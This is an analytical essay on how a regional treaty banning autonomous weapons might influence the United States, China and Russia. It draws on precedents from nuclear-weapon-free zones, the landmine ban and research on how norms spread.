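A regional treaty on autonomous weapons could affect the United States, China or Russia in four ways. These countries could accept obligations by ratifying a protocol. They could lose bases and customers in the region. Their own officials, voters and allies could come to see the weapons as disreputable. The regional rule could also develop into global law. Each of these effects has occurred with some other weapon, though rarely because of a region alone.

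### What the nuclear protocols changed

Five regions have banned nuclear weapons from their territory. Central Asia was the last, in a treaty signed in 2006. Each treaty has a protocol in which nuclear-weapon states promise not to use the weapons against its members.

| Zone | Who ratified the promise | Exceptions they kept | Known change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America, 1967 | All five | Declarations by Britain, France, Russia and the United States | Britain ordered its nuclear-armed ships to stay three miles from the Falklands |
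| South Pacific, 1985 | All but the United States | Declarations by Britain, France and Russia | France must give notice before testing there again, but had already stopped |
| Southeast Asia, 1995 | None | No promise to qualify | None |
| Africa, 1996 | All but the United States | British declarations, and the dispute over Diego Garcia | None |
| Central Asia, 2006 | All but the United States | Declarations by Britain, France and Russia, whose older defence treaty with some members stays in force | None |

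The five powers have ratified 17 of a possible 25 promises, and the United States has ratified one of its five. But Britain's order in 1982 is the only known case in which a protocol affected a military operation, and it did little to hinder the navy.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence, however, because navies do not publish where their nuclear weapons go, and a government could have changed a patrol or a plan without outsiders knowing. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nobody has tested the main promise.

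### States that promise what they would do anyway

Most states keep most of their treaty obligations, and in the early 1990s some scholars concluded that treaties hardly need enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that governments choose which treaties to join. They compared these scholars to a school board member who hears about as many mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras have cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, as in a rival district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, just as governments may join treaties that require little of them.

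In their view, the important measure of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would otherwise have done. Governments can easily keep shallow promises, but deep ones tempt them to cheat and so need the threat of punishment. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A cut of 5 per cent holds if the injured country retaliates for two periods after any cheating. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent.

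The nuclear protocols fit this argument well. China attached no exceptions to its promise in Latin America, but it had already declared in 1964 that it would never use nuclear weapons first, so the promise added nothing to its policy. The United States has not ratified four of the protocols, but between 2010 and 2022 three administrations promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that kept their NPT obligations. Those promises cover nearly every member of the zones, so ratification would probably have changed American plans very little.

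Promises by a region's own states can be just as shallow, because the countries that call most strongly for limits on autonomous weapons mostly have no such weapons. VCDNP's *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, a summary of an article by Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, finds that small states in the Global South tend to want a strict treaty. Large states such as China and India are acquiring military AI, and middle-sized states facing armed violence at home or nearby are generally less supportive of a treaty. If only the small states join a regional treaty, even perfect compliance will be weak evidence that the treaty works.

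Governments that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join the NPT, which makes the treaty look more effective than it is. But this selection effect may not explain everything. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu allowed for it in a 2016 statistical study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The regional zones are difficult to study in this way because every state in Latin America and Central Asia has joined, leaving no outsiders there for comparison.

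A promise can also demand more of a state over time. Today, Latin American armies could give up autonomous weapons that target people and lose almost nothing, but the same promise will be much harder to keep if guerrillas are flying autonomous drones in 2035. The selection objection is therefore a reason for regions to agree early, but also a reason to expect trouble later, when members find out what they have given up. None of the three regions could retaliate effectively against the United States, China or Russia, so those powers would face no threat of punishment at any stage.

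### Closing bases and markets

A government can close a foreign base on its own land without anyone else's consent. Ecuador's 2008 constitution banned foreign military bases, and American surveillance crews left the airfield at Manta the following year. In March 2024 Niger's military government cancelled its defence agreement with the United States. By September American troops had left Agadez, where they had built a drone base for about $110 million.

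The United States lost something useful both times but did not change how it used the aircraft. It kept flying over the eastern Pacific from El Salvador and Curaçao, and after Niger it approached governments on the West African coast. Niger, meanwhile, had invited Russian instructors, and its order evicting the United States put no limit on Russian weapons.

A regional ban would make such moves harder, because the neighbours would have the same rule, but it could not stop an outside power from using ships. New Zealand's law on nuclear-armed ships is not an encouraging precedent either. American warships stayed away for more than thirty years, and the Navy kept its policy of refusing to say which ships carried nuclear weapons. By the time it sent a destroyer in 2016, its surface ships no longer carried such weapons, because President George H. W. Bush had withdrawn them in 1991 as the Soviet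 Union fell apart.

The three regions have less market leverage over the United States and Russia than over smaller exporters, because they buy too few advanced weapons to influence American or Russian designs. Turkey is easier to influence because Baykar, its best-known drone maker, earns most of its revenue abroad and sells to several African governments. The Arms Control Association's *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, the full version of Hoppenbrouwers's article, lists Turkey among the countries that argue against new law. A manufacturer might still sell Africa a version that always needs an operator's approval if it would otherwise lose the sale. That would be a real change, but it would not affect the weapons Turkey keeps for itself.

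### How small states spread a rule

Concern for its reputation can restrain a state that has made no commitment. In 1998 the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how a norm, a shared standard of proper conduct, gains this influence. Committed individuals and groups first persuade a few governments. Once enough have accepted the norm, others follow quickly because they want to fit in and be respected, a stage known as a norm cascade. Eventually people stop arguing about the rule, as they have about the immunity of medics in war.

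Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that a norm rarely begins to spread rapidly before about a third of the world's states have accepted it. Campaigners for women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to win the vote in 20 countries, and another 48 countries followed in the next twenty years. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to adopt women's suffrage, and the United States and Britain took ten to twenty years longer. The first intergovernmental agency on women's issues was a regional one, the Inter-American Commission of Women, founded in 1928.

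A third of the UN's 193 members is 65 states. Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific islands have 45 members, so they would need at least 20 African states to reach that threshold. All three regions together have 99 members. By September 2026, 130 states, twice the threshold, had expressed support for a binding treaty, though expressing support is much easier than accepting a treaty's limits.

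It also matters which states accept the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink called a state critical if the norm's purpose would suffer without it. France and Britain both made landmines, so their decision in mid-1997 to support a ban counted for more than the support of a country that had never made or used any. Costa Rica's support for a norm on autonomous weapons likewise counts for less, because the country has never made or used them. Israel, Turkey and South Korea would be critical, and none of them is in the three regions.

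In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Acharya argues that local leaders adapt such norms by selecting a foreign idea, trimming it and attaching it to beliefs they already hold, a process he calls localization. He compares two proposals put to ASEAN in the 1990s. One called for security talks that included outside powers, and ASEAN built a new forum for them. The other would have let members comment on or intervene in one another's internal affairs, and it led to only a few weak arrangements. Leaders could present the talks as an extension of what they already did, but the second proposal conflicted with their rule against interference.

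The regional texts on autonomous weapons also adapt rules to local concerns. Caribbean governments added gangs and policing to a debate about war, and African ministers paired human control with a sovereign right to use AI for security. These changes make a rule easier to accept at home. They could also leave three regions with three different rules, in which case an outside power would cite the loosest one.

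Acharya's later article, *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011), describes rules that weaker states create to protect their autonomy from domination, neglect or abuse by stronger ones. His main case is the 1955 conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where leaders around India's Jawaharlal Nehru worked against membership in Cold War alliances. One of those alliances, the American-led Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, never had more than three Asian members: Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand. Some choices to join or stay out depended on how much a state feared China and the Soviet Union, but a shared standard among neighbours probably also made it harder for the United States to find partners.

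Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone, which followed the Cuban missile crisis, is a good example of a rule that a region adopts to protect itself from outside powers' conflicts. A regional treaty on autonomous weapons would be another, since its supporters complain that the Geneva talks have neglected them. Its success would depend first on whether it kept the region out of other countries' wars. Changing the major powers' policies would be a secondary benefit.

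For *Norm-making and the Global South*, Bode (2019) attended two meetings of the Geneva talks, interviewed participants and counted formal contributions. She found that many developing countries at first regarded autonomous weapons as a "science fiction issue". Only five supporters of a ban contributed in 2014, but by 2018 there were 18, almost all from the Global South. They used the CCW as a platform and worked closely with campaigners, as Canada and Norway had done on landmines and cluster munitions.

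Bode's counts measure only participation, which was uneven. Between 2014 and early 2019, 39 of the 72 Global South parties contributed, compared with 35 of the other 53. She suggests three signs of success: more states supporting meaningful human control, armed forces adopting it in their practice and doctrine, and a legal rule. The number of supporting states has clearly grown since she wrote, but there is still no legal rule.

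### American landmine policy without a signature

The strongest evidence that a treaty can restrain a major power that has not joined it comes from landmines. The United States never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, but it has not produced antipersonnel mines since that year, according to Just Security's *U.S. Edges Landmine Treaty Path*, written after President Obama narrowed American landmine policy in 2014. According to Just Security's *Undermining Norms?*, by Naomi Egel and Adam Bower, American forces used such mines only once between the 1991 Gulf War and 2021, in a minor case in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States had also exported none since 1992 and had spent more than two billion dollars on alternatives.

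In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower explains how American policy on mines changed. American officials said they shared the campaigners' humanitarian concern, and the campaigners kept pointing out that American policy didn't match those words. Each time, officials conceded a little. They then needed replacements for the mines, so the armed forces changed their purchases, tactics and doctrine until few commanders planned to use mines.

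Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The export halt and the last large-scale use both came before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused them, though the campaign for a ban may have contributed to the export halt. Stigma also seems to have worked best where mines were least useful. American forces, usually the side on the move, had little need for them in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Obama's policy kept an exception for Korea, where the Pentagon most wanted them.

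In January 2020 the Trump administration reversed the policy, letting commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere in the world, though only in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". Egel and Bower found no new use or purchases in the following year and a half. They also noted that the Pentagon finished its review in 2018 but waited two years to publish the result, which suggests some embarrassment. President Biden restored most of Obama's limits in June 2022. Late in 2024 he sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, ending a 32-year pause in exports, according to *Issue Brief US Policy Landmines* (2021, since updated) by the Quaker lobby group FCNL. In December 2025, according to press reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to Biden's restrictions.

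*The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024), published by the American research organization CNA, had warned that a president can undo a policy more easily than a treaty. Almost thirty years of restraint was a large effect for a treaty the United States had rejected, but it lasted only until an important partner badly needed the mines.

### Europe's withdrawals from the mine ban

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty gave up more than the United States did. Italy, once among the world's largest mine producers, destroyed about seven million mines. Joining the treaty was therefore a deep commitment by the standard of Downs and colleagues, and Italy has kept it.

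The five members that left the Ottawa Treaty, all near Russia, announced their plans in 2025, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions convention that March. Ukraine, which cannot complete a withdrawal while it is at war, says it has "suspended" the treaty instead. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

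The withdrawals have not spread beyond Russia's neighbours, and about 160 states remain in the treaty. A norm can survive the loss of a few frightened members. But the states that left were rich democracies with strong legal traditions, and they changed their minds within a few years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An African or Latin American government facing a serious attack would be under similar pressure to abandon a ban on autonomous weapons, which improve every year.

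Bower reached a more hopeful conclusion in a 2017 book comparing the mine ban with the International Criminal Court, both founded without the United States, Russia or China as members. According to *Norms Without the Great Powers*, a review of the book by Birdsall (2018), Bower found the mine ban more successful because it interfered less with sovereignty and did not rely on powerful states to carry it out, whereas the court needs their help to arrest suspects. Bower also judged that waiting for the great powers would not have served either cause better.

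Like the mine ban, a regional treaty on autonomous weapons could operate without help from the major powers, but giving up these weapons would be a greater military sacrifice. By the 1990s many officers doubted the value of mines. In 1996 the ICRC published a study, endorsed by dozens of serving and retired commanders, which concluded that the limited usefulness of mines did not justify the harm to civilians. Few commanders would now reach that conclusion about drones that find their own targets.

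### From regional zones to a global nuclear ban

Nuclear-weapon-free zones spread slowly, though more than 100 states now belong to one. Latin America's was the only one in an inhabited region for 18 years, and the fifth such zone came 39 years after the first. Later drafters borrowed the Latin American treaty's main ideas, including its protocols for outside powers, and adapted them, much as Acharya's account of localization would predict. The South Pacific added a ban on dumping radioactive waste, and Africa added a ban on nuclear weapons research.

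Hamel-Green, an Australian scholar, argued in 2018 that the zones helped to prevent or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons and to discredit them as a basis for regional security. His claim about prevention seems generous, because Argentina, Brazil and South Africa each gave up its programme for other reasons before it fully joined its zone. The zones also secured binding promises from nuclear-weapon states that the NPT does not contain, and these are easier to document than an effect on the spread of weapons.

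The UN adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021. It extends the nuclear-weapon-free zones' bans on making, testing, stationing and using the weapons to any state that joins, and its preamble reaffirms the zones' value. Bode notes that 98 of the 122 states that voted for it came from the Global South, and that Mexico, Chile, South Africa and Costa Rica were among its main supporters. Hamel-Green points out that the treaty also imposes duties that could strengthen the zones, including helping victims of nuclear tests.

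After fifty years, the regional rules have become a global treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The United States, Britain and France said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join. More than 70 states are now parties, over a third of the UN's members. That is past Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold for a norm cascade, but no cascade has followed among the states that have the weapons. Allies under American nuclear protection have also stayed out, including Australia, a member of the South Pacific nuclear-free zone.

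A norm can survive the opposition of great powers. Some researchers think their opposition can even help a norm, because smaller governments gain prestige by leading without them. That may explain why the nuclear ban treaty won so many votes, but the treaty has not changed nuclear arsenals.

In 1996, the International Court of Justice considered what nuclear-weapon-free zones meant for states outside them, after the General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court found that the treaties on making, possessing and testing the weapons showed growing concern and could foreshadow a general ban on use, but did not amount to one. By eleven votes to three, it found no comprehensive and universal ban in treaty law or custom.

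The court observed that nuclear-weapon states had promised not to use the weapons in the Latin American and South Pacific zones but had kept exceptions, and that these exceptions had "met with no objection" from the zones' members. OPANAL's members now regularly ask those states to withdraw the declarations containing the exceptions, which at least puts an objection on record. Drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should object in writing as soon as an outside power attaches a similar declaration, because a court may treat silence as acceptance.

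The court also explained why no customary ban on using nuclear weapons had formed. Many states believed that their use was unlawful, but others showed "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence". General Assembly resolutions against nuclear weapons did not establish a ban, because many states had voted against them or abstained.

The resolutions on autonomous weapons have much larger majorities, with only five votes against in October 2026, but they would still be poor evidence of customary law. They call for negotiations on an instrument, which implies that most governments think the rule they want does not exist yet. The states that voted against them also include those whose practice a court would examine most closely. On small arms, the inter-American convention helped to shape a global protocol, but the United States and Russia have not joined the protocol, even though it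 does not restrict armies.

### Promises about weapons in daily use

When a nuclear power promises not to use nuclear weapons against Jamaica or Fiji, it gives up something it has no intention of doing. Its armed forces can keep the promise without changing their training, equipment or plans, and any violation would be obvious within minutes.

Autonomous weapons differ on both points. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, note that armed forces are reportedly already using systems that might count as autonomous, such as loitering munitions. A promise not to use them would therefore require soldiers to stop using these systems or to keep separate procedures for each region. A violation would also be much harder to prove.

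Daily use can also weaken the rule itself. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that the usual accounts of norms concentrate too much on what diplomats discuss, and that armed forces also set standards of acceptable conduct by how they develop and use weapons. If operators routinely approve a computer's choice in two seconds, officers may come to regard two seconds as proper human control, whatever a treaty says. Each year of using autonomous weapons may make restraint seem less normal, whereas the habit of nuclear restraint has grown stronger with every year without use.

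The promise would be harder for the United States and Russia to make than for China. China might sign first, because it has no recent record of using force in Latin America, Africa or the Pacific islands and it signed the early nuclear protocols readily. But it defines autonomous weapons so narrowly that its signature could mean almost nothing unless the protocol used the region's definition. The United States attacked boats and then Caracas in 2025 and 2026, and is unlikely to give up a type of weapon in the Caribbean. Russian forces are fighting in Mali and use drones in Ukraine every day. Zając argues that outside powers would gain from regional bans because they want to keep the weapons from unstable governments. That is a reason for them to support limits on the region's armies, but not on their own.

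A narrower promise has better prospects. An outside power might agree not to attack a region's members with weapons that select and strike people without human approval, while keeping autonomous defences against missiles and drones. When the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, it kept the requirement that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American lawyers could present a narrow promise as consistent with that policy. The promise would be shallow, in the sense used by Downs and colleagues. It would still be worth having if it came before armies routinely used such weapons against people, because a later government would then have to break a promise to do so.
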